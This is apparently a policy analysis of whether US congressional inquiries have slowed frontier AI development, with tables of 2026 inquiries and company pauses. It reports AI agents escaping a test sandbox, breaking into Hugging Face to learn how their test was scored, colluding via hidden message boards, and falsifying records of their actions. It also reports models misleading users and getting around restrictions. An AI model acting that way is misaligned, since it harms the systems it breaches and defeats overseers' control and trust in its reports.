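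Frontier AI is a general technology, like gene splicing, but each model is also a product. A company could therefore quite plausibly postpone one alarming release in the week of a hearing, as happened with Instagram Kids, and keep training the next model. Developers would respond to restrictions on the technique itself by working around them, as Genentech did. If officials discouraged large pretraining runs, for example, developers could shift their effort to later training.

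AI most clearly meets the condition of having few American developers. Congress could question five chief executives at a single hearing. But social media executives have testified many times, so hearings alone may not slow an industry. Stopping a technology in America also does not necessarily stop it abroad, since Britain and France still flew Concorde after Congress cut funding for the American supersonic airliner.

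The airliner's opponents also had an advantage that critics of AI lack. Boeing's programme needed the approval of both chambers to continue, so a majority in the Senate was enough to end it. Private AI development continues unless Congress passes a law to restrict it.

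## What has oversight got from AI companies so far?

Congress began asking frontier developers about their pace of development in 2023, at first by inviting them to testify. On 16 May that year, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the most powerful models. He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. OpenAI's plans did not result from the hearing, because Altman had said much the same at an MIT event in April.

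That autumn Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed forums where executives, researchers and critics explained AI to senators. In 2024 his bipartisan working group recommended that the government spend at least $32 billion on AI development and safeguards. Congress has done little to follow up, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, and it never created the licensing agency Altman proposed.

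### Chatbots and children

The inquiries of 2025 coincided with changes to products, though the inquiries concerned how children used chatbots. On 14 August Reuters published parts of an internal Meta rulebook that allowed the company's chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chaired the Judiciary subcommittee on crime, opened an investigation the next day, so press attention prompted the first change before Congress had asked for anything.

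At the end of August, Meta said it would also train its chatbots to avoid romance and self-harm in conversations with teenagers. Hawley's deadline for documents was still three weeks away, and Meta had just received a warning letter from 44 state attorneys general. It is hard to say whether Hawley's request or the letter concerned Meta more.

On 16 September parents testified to Hawley's subcommittee that ChatGPT and other chatbots had harmed their children. OpenAI announced the same day that it would build a system to estimate users' ages and restrict what minors could do. The timing resembles that of the Instagram Kids pause. But the parents of a teenager who had died had sued OpenAI three weeks earlier, and the company had promised parental controls before the hearing.

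Hawley asked for more documents two days after the hearing. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed Over Risks to Teen Safety After Senate Testimony* (2025) describes his letter to Altman, and Senator Hawley's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025) reproduces the text, in which he blames the companies' products for "a grave harm to children".

Character.AI made the largest change. On 29 October it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November, and that it would limit them to two hours a day until then. The day before, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. Character.AI cited news reports and questions from regulators. It had also spent a year fighting the lawsuit over a Florida teenager's suicide, more families had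 sued in September, and the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry. The lawsuits probably mattered most, since they could cost the company money whether or not Congress acted, though the bill may have influenced the date of the announcement.

Members of Congress kept writing to AI companies. Senator Britt's *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies* (2025) describes letters in which senators of both parties asked eight companies to commit to regular safety disclosures. In June 2026 Representative Foushee (2026) and colleagues urged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to act on reports linking their chatbots to shootings and suicides.

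The changes companies made for minors restricted who could use a product and for what purposes. A developer can make such changes without delaying a training run, and teenagers' conversations with fictional characters are a small part of what a frontier model is for.

### Political speech and Chinese technology

Committees have also investigated AI companies for reasons unrelated to safety or the pace of development. In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, asked 16 technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, for their communications with the Biden administration about AI. He wanted to know whether officials had pressed them to make their models suppress lawful speech. He sent letters rather than subpoenas, although he had subpoenaed Google's parent company a week earlier in a related inquiry into content moderation. The request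 could have affected safety, because companies may discuss less with the government if they expect the opposing political party to demand their correspondence.

In November 2025 the House Homeland Security Committee invited Anthropic's Dario Amodei to testify about Chinese state-sponsored hackers who had used the company's model, Claude. According to the Washington Examiner's *House committee invites Anthropic CEO to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack*, the committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino, thought the attack showed what such hackers could do even when providers "maintain strong safeguards". To the December hearing, Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who leads its team that tests models for dangerous abilities.

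The same committee opened a joint inquiry in April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and the software company Anysphere. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) describes the inquiry as covering American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If the inquiry persuades those companies to buy American models instead, frontier developers will earn more revenue and could move slightly faster.

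Members also learned from meetings where they made no demands. At a House Oversight roundtable in April 2026, Republican Eli Crane asked the panel whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would put sensible safeguards in place, according to Representative Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that a month later Anthropic gave Homeland Security members a live demonstration of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Members can learn a good deal from a demonstration, though the company chooses what they see.

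### The incidents of July 2026

Congress began to ask harder questions after a series of accidents in safety testing. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software for other developers, announced that an intruder had broken into its systems. It said it suspected an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself. Five days later OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible.

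OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability, with their usual safeguards lowered, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models exploited an unknown flaw in another company's software to get online and then broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety groups, examine the agents' behaviour for six days. They found that more than 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). Some agents also falsified records of their actions.

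Anthropic started reviewing its own tests two days after OpenAI's announcement. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, the first of them in April. According to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs*, the models had reached the internet from within, or while using, an outside evaluator's test environment. Anthropic said a misunderstanding with the evaluator, Irregular, had left the environment connected. It classed the incidents as operational failures because, it said, the models had mistaken the real internet for a simulation.

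### The August letters

The first formal request came on 31 July, when Andy Ogles, the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, asked OpenAI for a briefing. In their letter, posted by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), they expressed concern that OpenAI had failed to detect the attack in real time. They set no deadline and did not ask for documents. If OpenAI gave the briefing, it probably did so in private.

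On 10 August House Democrats asked for much more. Representative Casar (2026) of Texas and 28 colleagues sent Altman 23 questions, many with several parts, and asked OpenAI to publish its logs of the incident. Casar (2026) and 21 colleagues sent Amodei 17 questions and a similar request. Both companies had until 24 August to respond, but the signatories, as members of the minority, could not compel an answer.

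Most of the questions were about what the models had done, who was watching, and how often similar things had happened, but a few were about the pace of development. The members asked Altman whether OpenAI had paused training on all its models or only on the one it had deactivated, and how it had decided it was safe to resume. They asked both companies whether they would keep pursuing recursively self-improving AI before they had safeguards to prevent another incident.

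On the same day, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked Speaker Mike Johnson in a letter to schedule open hearings where the chief executives would testify under oath. Johnson's spokesman did not respond to MeriTalk's questions about the letter.

Senator Bernie Sanders went further. He wrote to Altman, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg that they were "losing control" of their technology, and asked them to pause the development of new models (Rozen, 2026, *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*). His request had no legal force, but it was the most direct attempt to slow AI development among the demands members made that summer.

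### What the companies answered

Anthropic replied on 24 August, the day of the deadline, and OpenAI replied a week late. Representative Casar posted both replies online and called each "insufficient" (*Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026).

OpenAI referred him to material it or others had already published, including a conference talk, a blog post and the METR and Redwood findings. Casar (2026) listed nine matters that it had left open. Among them were:

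- how many times its models had reached the internet without permission, since a footnote in the reply mentioned earlier cases in May and June but did not count them;
- whether monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests, as Reuters had reported;
- what risk level OpenAI had assigned to the models under its own safety policy, and whether the required safeguards were in place;
- whether it had told any law enforcement or other government agency about the incident.

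Mother Jones reported that OpenAI handed over some of the logs with its reply, but Casar wrote in a letter of 2 September that the company had failed to release them.

Anthropic's reply seems to have been more useful. The company explained that in one incident, its Mythos 5 model correctly worked out that publishing a piece of software would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then convinced itself that they were simulated. Anthropic ran further experiments to test whether the model really believed this. Casar (2026) complained that the company gave few of the results and did not fully answer most of the 17 questions. It did not tell him how often its models had exceeded their permitted limits in the past year, or which internal systems a compromised model could reach.

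Casar was not neutral, since he was about to sponsor a House bill to pause advanced AI development. But his complaints are specific, and anyone can compare them with the companies' replies. Both companies also had reasons to withhold some of what he wanted. Full logs might show other people how to copy an attack, and a company that expects lawsuits will be reluctant to disclose how many accidents it has had.

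Neither company answered the question about recursive self-improvement. Casar then asked Anthropic more precisely whether it would delay comparable training runs or releases until METR had finished reviewing the company's incidents. He asked both companies for full answers by 15 September.

### Two senators write to OpenAI

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Six days later Blumenthal (2026) asked Altman why the company had released a model it described as "less monitorable" within weeks of losing control of its agents. He also asked how it had failed to notice nearly 20,000 messages that agents had left on an abandoned German website, and whether it had restricted METR's outside investigation. METR had mostly examined one week of activity, 7–13 July, although the agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May.

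Hawley opened a formal investigation of OpenAI on the same day, this time as chair of a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee on disaster management. Unlike Casar, he belonged to the majority. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he sent Altman 16 questions and a request for a wide range of documents, due on 1 October. He noted that the investigators could not query the unreleased model responsible for 95 per cent of the attack activity, and that OpenAI had redacted important details about it.

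Hawley mainly accused OpenAI of knowing that its agents were misbehaving and letting the tests continue. METR's assessment did not establish when the company found out. Casar's letters partly answer that question, using OpenAI's own report and other published accounts. An internal team saw the agents' unauthorised communication in late May but did not escalate it, and security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July. A committee could subpoena employees' messages from those weeks, which would show how much managers understood.

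OpenAI responded to the senators in public, through a spokesman who told the Associated Press that it had investigated thoroughly and published a detailed report. Reuters' *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reports that the company also called for mandatory national rules on testing, independent assessment and incident reporting. OpenAI would have to follow such rules only if Congress passed them, while its answers to Hawley's questions were due in three weeks.

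Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) said OpenAI was unlikely to comply, given its record with House members, and called the investigation a mild concession to public anger. Hawley does not appear to have published a reply from OpenAI or issued a subpoena since. He could not have issued a subpoena alone, and in January a Democrat will replace him and decide whether to continue the investigation.

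The election also interrupted the work. On 15 September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to take up AI legislation immediately. The House was about to recess until after the midterms, and Johnson sent members home a day early, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

### Testimony in New York, and an October request

On 5 October, while the House was away, representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testified under oath to the New York City Council about the risks of AI. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026) reports that Meta had agreed to come, while the other three accepted only after the council threatened to subpoena them. SpaceX's AI business did not attend, even after the council subpoenaed Elon Musk.

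The threat of a subpoena got three reluctant companies to send witnesses, which suggests that committee chairs in Washington could get companies to appear the same way in January. But none of the four witnesses would put a number on the risk of a catastrophe, and the council's speaker, Julie Menin, called their answers "troubling at best". The companies also sent policy and testing staff, who have less authority over training schedules than a chief executive.

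Later that month House Democrats sent the letter asking five developers to report unintended behaviour within 48 hours. This was more ambitious than a list of questions about one accident because it would have committed the companies to continuous reporting. It was also harder to check, since outsiders cannot tell whether a company that reports nothing had no incidents or kept quiet about them. A bill by Republican Nathaniel Moran would make some reporting compulsory, but more slowly. Companies would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about certain dangerous incidents, and the department would then have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious threats, according to PYMNTS.

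Anthropic did publish examples of its models' unintended actions that October, including cases where Claude got around restrictions to reach data it was not supposed to have. Common Dreams' *Alarm as AI Leaders Privately Weigh Scenarios of Post-Catastrophe Public 'Revolt'* does not cite a congressional request as the reason. Anthropic had been disclosing such incidents since July, so it may well have published these without one.

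After the election, two House Oversight subcommittees held a hearing on 2 December on how to respond to AI-enabled attacks (House Oversight Committee, *Defend, Detect, Disclose*, 2026). The witnesses were outside experts. One of them, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, argued that the July incidents came from human decisions about how to set up the tests, and that companies could be held responsible for them under existing law. Democrats promised investigations from January (CyberScoop, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, 2026). Frost said that companies could not call their models too strong to control while leaving gaps in their own security.

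The next hearing, on 10 December, concerns frontier AI and encryption. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* lists four witnesses, none from a frontier developer. Hendrix and Jackson note that Ramirez, who asked for the OpenAI briefing and helped lead the call for chief executives to testify, now wants to chair that committee's oversight subcommittee.

### Information, products and pace

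The table covers the inquiries that dealt with safety and separates what Congress learned from what companies changed. "None known" means that no public evidence links a change to the inquiry.

| Inquiry | Tool | Information obtained | Product changed | Frontier development slowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman hearing and Senate forums, 2023 | Invitations | Altman's plans for GPT-5 | None known | None known |
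| Chatbots and children, 2025 | Letters, a hearing, a bill | Parents' testimony | Limits for minors, with other causes | None known |
| Ogles and Ramirez, July 2026 | Letter | Any briefing was private | None known | None known |
| Casar and colleagues, August 2026 | Letters from the minority | Partial replies | None known | None known |
| Blumenthal and Hawley, September 2026 | Letters, one from a chair | A public statement | None known | None known |
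| Request to five developers, October 2026 | Letter from the minority | Hard to verify | None known | None known |

As the second column shows, members asked for information in all these cases, and no committee compelled a frontier developer to provide it. The record therefore shows only how companies treat requests they can lawfully ignore, and a subpoena might get more.

Congress achieved less than the table suggests, because companies had already published some of the information in it. OpenAI presented its findings at a security conference on 6 August, four days before Casar wrote. The outside investigation appeared two days after his deadline, but OpenAI might have commissioned it without pressure from Congress, because its customers and Hugging Face also wanted an explanation. Casar's letters were probably most useful for showing what the companies would not say. A new chair could use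 his unanswered questions to draft a subpoena for logs, internal messages and safety classifications, and put the remaining questions to witnesses in depositions.

Companies have changed their products when they faced lawsuits, bad publicity and a threatened law all at once, and had little to lose by conceding. The July incidents created similar pressure, but Casar and Hawley mostly asked for explanations, and a company can explain how it monitors its agents without changing how it does so.

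The best evidence of whether oversight has slowed AI development is what the companies did after members of Congress asked them to stop or wait. OpenAI released Astra 24 days after Sanders asked for a pause, and Anthropic kept finishing training runs into the autumn. Either company may have delayed some work, but neither made the general pause that Sanders requested. OpenAI did put its largest planned training run on hold that August, but Altman had said publicly on 28 July, before any of the letters described here, that the company had "paused training".

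The executive branch had interrupted the use of frontier models much faster. When the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic in June, they affected users worldwide within hours, and the two sides took eighteen days to negotiate a resolution, according to Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). OpenAI also limited public access to GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration. Senators had no part in those talks and complained that they were opaque.

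## What has delayed frontier models in practice?

Frontier developers held back their own models at least seven times in 2026, usually because of what they found in testing. The table gives the length of each delay and the company's reason.

| Company and date | What it held back | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from April | Public release of Mythos Preview | At least until the end of September | Misuse by hackers |
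| OpenAI, July–August | Reinforcement learning on its newest models | Two weeks, but longer for the largest run | Weak security and monitoring |
| OpenAI, August | Some work on Astra, and its release | Until 3 September, original date unknown | Astra's hacking ability |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 6 to 11 days | A model that got online |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | Bad behaviour in tests |
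| Google, from 30 September | Public release of Gemini 4 Argon | No end date | Misuse by hackers |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Time to improve safety |

### Releases to a chosen few

In April, Anthropic let only a small number of trusted organisations use Mythos Preview, and the White House opposed wider access. Anthropic had already trained the model, so the restriction delayed customers' access rather than development. The company had released Mythos and Fable to the public by June, when the export controls interrupted access, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

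Google took a similar approach with Gemini 4 Argon. It gave the model to vetted cybersecurity experts, offered the US government early access, and said it would collect testers' feedback before a wider release. Customers had already waited through what Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, called a long gap at the top of Google's range.

Four weeks later Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which it also limited to cybersecurity experts. *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon Tops Benchmarks, But You Can't Use It* (Park, 2026) mentions a review that found the model only slightly better than Argon. Still, Google had evidently kept developing models while the public waited.

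Fear of hackers is enough to explain these restrictions. Google may also have wanted to please the administration, since it announced Argon a day after its chief executive signed the White House accord, but no public evidence links the decision to a congressional committee.

### OpenAI stops training twice

On 20 July, OpenAI interrupted its own training by shutting down a service it used for that work after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the newest models the company planned to release. Staff then reviewed the suspended work piece by piece to decide what could safely resume.

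According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the largest planned run had to wait until 28 August. That was 39 days after the July shutdown, but OpenAI did not say when the run would otherwise have started, so the delay may have been shorter.

Separately, on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that after testing Astra, it could not rule out that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. It paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules. Altman said the same day that Astra needed "a little longer" and that he did not want to restrict powerful models to a chosen few (Fiegerman, *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards*, 2026).

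OpenAI released Astra 27 days later and reserved its most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers. The release was probably delayed by weeks, but confirming this would require knowing the original launch date. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the slowdown possibly the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model because of its hacking ability.

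The Ukrainian report *OpenAI призупинила тестування штучного інтелекту через нові ризики* (Фраза) dates OpenAI's decision to about a week after Senator Sanders called for a pause. That date roughly fits the 18 August announcement but not the start of the pause, so his letter could at most have affected how long the largest run stayed on hold. Fortune (2026) points to a different outside influence on OpenAI's wording, because "pacing" echoed a public letter that safety experts had signed after the Hugging Face attack.

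The second halt is harder to date. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI stopped training on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites that summer. OpenAI later gave another trigger, a research model that had used a configuration error to get limited internet access in September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's figure of 11 days, which implies a start on 20 September. Perhaps OpenAI halted some work on the 20th and the rest on the 25th.

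OpenAI's safety explanation is believable, because the company found real faults during the pause. It had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the live internet. Congress may have added to the pressure, since Hawley and Blumenthal had written to the company on 9 September. But OpenAI restarted training on the day the documents were due to Hawley.

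Accidents do not always lead to a pause. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents from July to September, including break-ins by Google's and Meta's models, but the only halt it lists is at OpenAI. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, complained that the September pause had "a real competitive cost" and that they did not know whether other developers followed comparable standards. The arithmetic of self-regulation predicts this difficulty for a developer acting alone.

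Each pause was a one-off delay, but repeated pauses could amount to a lasting slowdown. One pause lasted two weeks and the other 11 days, so any training that both covered stopped for 25 of the 73 days between 20 July and 1 October, or about a third. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it expected to "hit pause" again.

Monitoring could also slow OpenAI for longer than either pause. The company estimated in August that monitoring its models takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If OpenAI had a fixed supply of chips and monitored all the work done on them, it would keep 1/1.2, or 83 per cent, of its former capacity for the work itself. If it monitored half the work, it would keep 1/1.1, or 91 per cent. In practice, developers keep adding chips, which could hide the loss.

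### What did the chief executives promise in September?

Between OpenAI's two halts, the heads of rival companies began to agree publicly that AI development should slow down. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed three steps. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restates them. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside safety reviewers with nearly the same access as employees. Second, democratic governments and the industry would govern the pace of AI together. Third, the United States would seek safety cooperation with China while keeping its export controls.

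Altman had told his staff that week that OpenAI was open to slowing down, possibly together with other developers, according to Exame's *Sam Altman diz a funcionários que a OpenAI está aberta a desacelerar* (2026). In 2023 he had rejected a widely signed letter calling for a pause. The change followed the public resignation of Jacob Coxon, a former pretraining researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, who accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Coxon's post drew more than 150 million views and the attention of members of Congress.

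After Amodei's essay appeared, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing". The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Altman distinguished "pacing" from "stopping" and said companies need not wait for a law or an antitrust exemption. He also disclosed that OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe enough, before starting reinforcement learning runs that it expects to make a model much more capable.

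At the time, none of the three named a model that it would release later than planned. Outsiders cannot check a promise to slow down without knowing the planned release date. Releases continued. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna that month, a rate that Gangwar (2026) called "breakneck speed" in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed in the last days of September, according to Schenck (2026) in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*. But the companies had probably trained most of these models before Amodei published his essay, so the releases are weak evidence that the promises were empty.

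At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. It handled complex jobs better than its predecessor but sometimes misled users about what it had done. It also carried on with tasks without permission and used outside tools when that could be risky. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026).

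The faults Jain described are specific enough to explain the cancellation on their own, though its timing again raises suspicion of political pressure. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* mentions a Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI agents that same week and a lawsuit that Florida's attorney general had brought in June. The hearing may have had more influence on OpenAI's willingness to discuss the cancellation, since a company can drop an unreleased model without telling anyone.

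Customers did not have to wait long. OpenAI hoped to reuse the base model, and TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (2026) expected a modified version fairly soon. GPT-6.2 Astra was available by November.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's delay comes earlier in development than any of the others. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay is mainly meant to secure the model's weights against theft and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend.

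Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The model may arrive less than six weeks late, however. Smaller-scale work continues and should recover some of the lost time, though far from all of it, according to a note in Amodei's essay summarised in a Russian report, Профиль's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*.

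According to the same report, Anthropic says it moved dozens of specialists to security projects in recent months and is now moving more than 100 others. They have found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. These are the company's own figures, and the number of problems is hard to interpret without knowing how severe they were. But if the more than 100 people would otherwise have worked on new models, moving them takes significant labor away from that work, and the effect could outlast the six weeks.

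Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei describes this as a small first step towards limiting recursive self-improvement.

Researchers can keep working with the previous model during the wait, so Anthropic loses less than 14 days. If each new model makes research *g* times as fast as the last one did, a wait of *w* days costs

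*w* × (1 − 1/*g*)

days of work at the new pace. With an invented speed-up of 20 per cent (*g* = 1.2), a 14-day wait costs 2.3 days. If Anthropic trained such a model every 75 days, the policy would slow it by about 3 per cent. If each model doubled the pace of research, the cost would rise to seven days. The rule therefore has little effect now and would matter more if AI research began to run away. Amodei has called a wait of 60 to 90 days a promising idea. At *g* = 1.2, 60 days would cost ten.

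### Why did Anthropic wait?

Amodei says the delay followed neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one. Several motives remain possible. Voters had elected a Democratic Congress on 3 November, METR published its finding about Anthropic's acceleration two days later, and Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November. Amodei also proposed a law in the essay that announced the delay.

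Amodei presents Anthropic's restraint as a demonstration of rules he wants Congress to adopt, whereas in theory companies restrain themselves to avoid a law. If he is sincere, he is trying to make a law more likely by showing that a leading developer can operate under one. A cynic would say that Anthropic wants to look responsible before control of the committees changes, and to influence rules that will bind its competitors. Both explanations depend on the possibility that Congress will legislate, so either would give Congress some indirect credit for the delay.

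The share listing could have encouraged or discouraged a delay. A company about to sell shares has a reason not to announce a delay to its next product, but one that has just raised $81 billion can more easily afford to wait. Investors did not seem to mind. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. The essay may not have caused the rise, because the price had swung widely since the listing, rising more than a third above the $83 offer price on the first day and then falling to $73.85 by 25 November.

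Another possible explanation is that the chips or training data for the new model were not ready in November, in which case Anthropic gave up less than six weeks.

The date of the decision would be the most useful evidence. If Anthropic decided before 3 November to move the start to January, the election result cannot have caused the delay, although the opinion polls might have. If it decided before 19 November, its prospectus is worth checking, since a company must disclose anything material to people buying its shares. Board minutes and the schedule for its chips would show whether the run could have begun in November. Messages between policy staff and research managers would show whether anyone had Congress in mind. A committee could subpoena all of these.

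Based on public information, real concern about safety seems to be the main cause, because Amodei had argued for slowing down since September and was already moving staff. The election may have influenced when and how he announced it.

### Pressure from outside the companies

In early December The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography, after both companies found weaknesses in methods that protect the internet. In their joint statement of 5 December, the companies described restricted access to the findings but did not announce a pause. The request is poor evidence of what Congress can do, because it came from an intelligence agency and even full compliance would not affect the training of general models.

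Local governments act more slowly but may be able to delay models for longer, because they can refuse permits for data centres. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, estimated that opponents blocked or delayed American projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025. Nobody can convert that sum into weeks of delay, because a developer that loses one site may find computing power elsewhere. But if a permit dispute made a developer wait six months to double its chips, any training run too large for its existing supply would start six months late, more than four times the delay that Anthropic announced.

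Shortages of chips, electricity or money would have the same effect. No company blamed a shortage for any of the delays in the table, though a company would probably rather talk about safety than admit to a shortage. Anthropic, at least, was not short of money, since it completed the largest share offering on record two weeks after the November sell-off.

### Did progress slow down?

Most published measures point to faster progress in 2026. But METR's assessment of Anthropic ended in October, so it could not have detected a delay that began in November.

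OpenAI has published data on its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. METR calculated from these data that the underlying prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Outsiders cannot verify the values, which come from tests on OpenAI's internal code. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report, says that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity mainly reflects pretraining, so the summer pause in reinforcement learning would barely affect it.

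The best hint of a slowdown is Ramez Naam's finding that OpenAI's models fell short of forecasts from June to October, a period that includes both of the company's pauses. But the models may have missed the forecasts while still improving at their earlier rate, and Naam's comparison cannot separate the effect of the pauses from the difficulty of real work.

The delays may be too short to detect. If the time horizon that METR measures doubles every 130.8 days, a two-week delay leaves it 7 per cent shorter on a given date than it would have been, and a six-week delay leaves it 20 per cent shorter. METR would struggle to detect either difference because of the limits of its task set.

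The model that Anthropic begins to pretrain in January will give a better indication, and its successor a better one still.

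## Can Congress slow AI through federal agencies and the budget?

Congress can press the federal officials who already have some power over AI companies, as well as question the companies themselves. It votes on the agencies' budgets, confirms their most senior officials and calls officials to testify. Feinstein's study suggests that hearings change how agencies behave, so a committee that cannot make a developer wait might get an agency to do it. But the agency would need the legal power to delay a model, and its leaders would have to be willing to use that power while President Trump is in office.

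### What can agencies require now?

| Agency | What it can require under present law | What it could delay |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce Department | Nothing; developers let it test models by agreement | A release, if the developer chooses to wait for the results |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce Department | Licences to export chips and technology | Foreign access to a model, and work by a developer's foreign staff |
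| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Answers to its questions, and honest claims to consumers | A release, usually after someone has complained |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Disclosure of facts that matter to investors | A share sale that would pay for chips |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Security measures at civilian federal agencies | Federal use of a model |
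| Pentagon | Terms in its own contracts, and exclusion of suppliers it considers a security risk | Military use of a model |

CAISI knows the most about frontier models but has the least power over them. It tests whether models can help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that these three companies, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, give the centre early access to their models, and that it has completed more than 40 evaluations. Congress has never written the centre into law, so a commerce secretary could shrink it or change its mission.

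The FTC can order a company to answer detailed questions without suspecting it of wrongdoing. It can also make a company delete finished models, as it did in a 2021 settlement with the photo app Everalbum over facial recognition models built from users' pictures. A similar order could force a frontier developer to spend months retraining, but the FTC would first need a case about consumers or their data. Trump removed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, so the agency is unlikely to bring such a case against his wishes.

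The federal government came closest to supervising AI training in October 2023. President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial supplies, to make developers report training runs above 10^26 calculations. Developers did not need permission for these runs, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

### The export order against Anthropic

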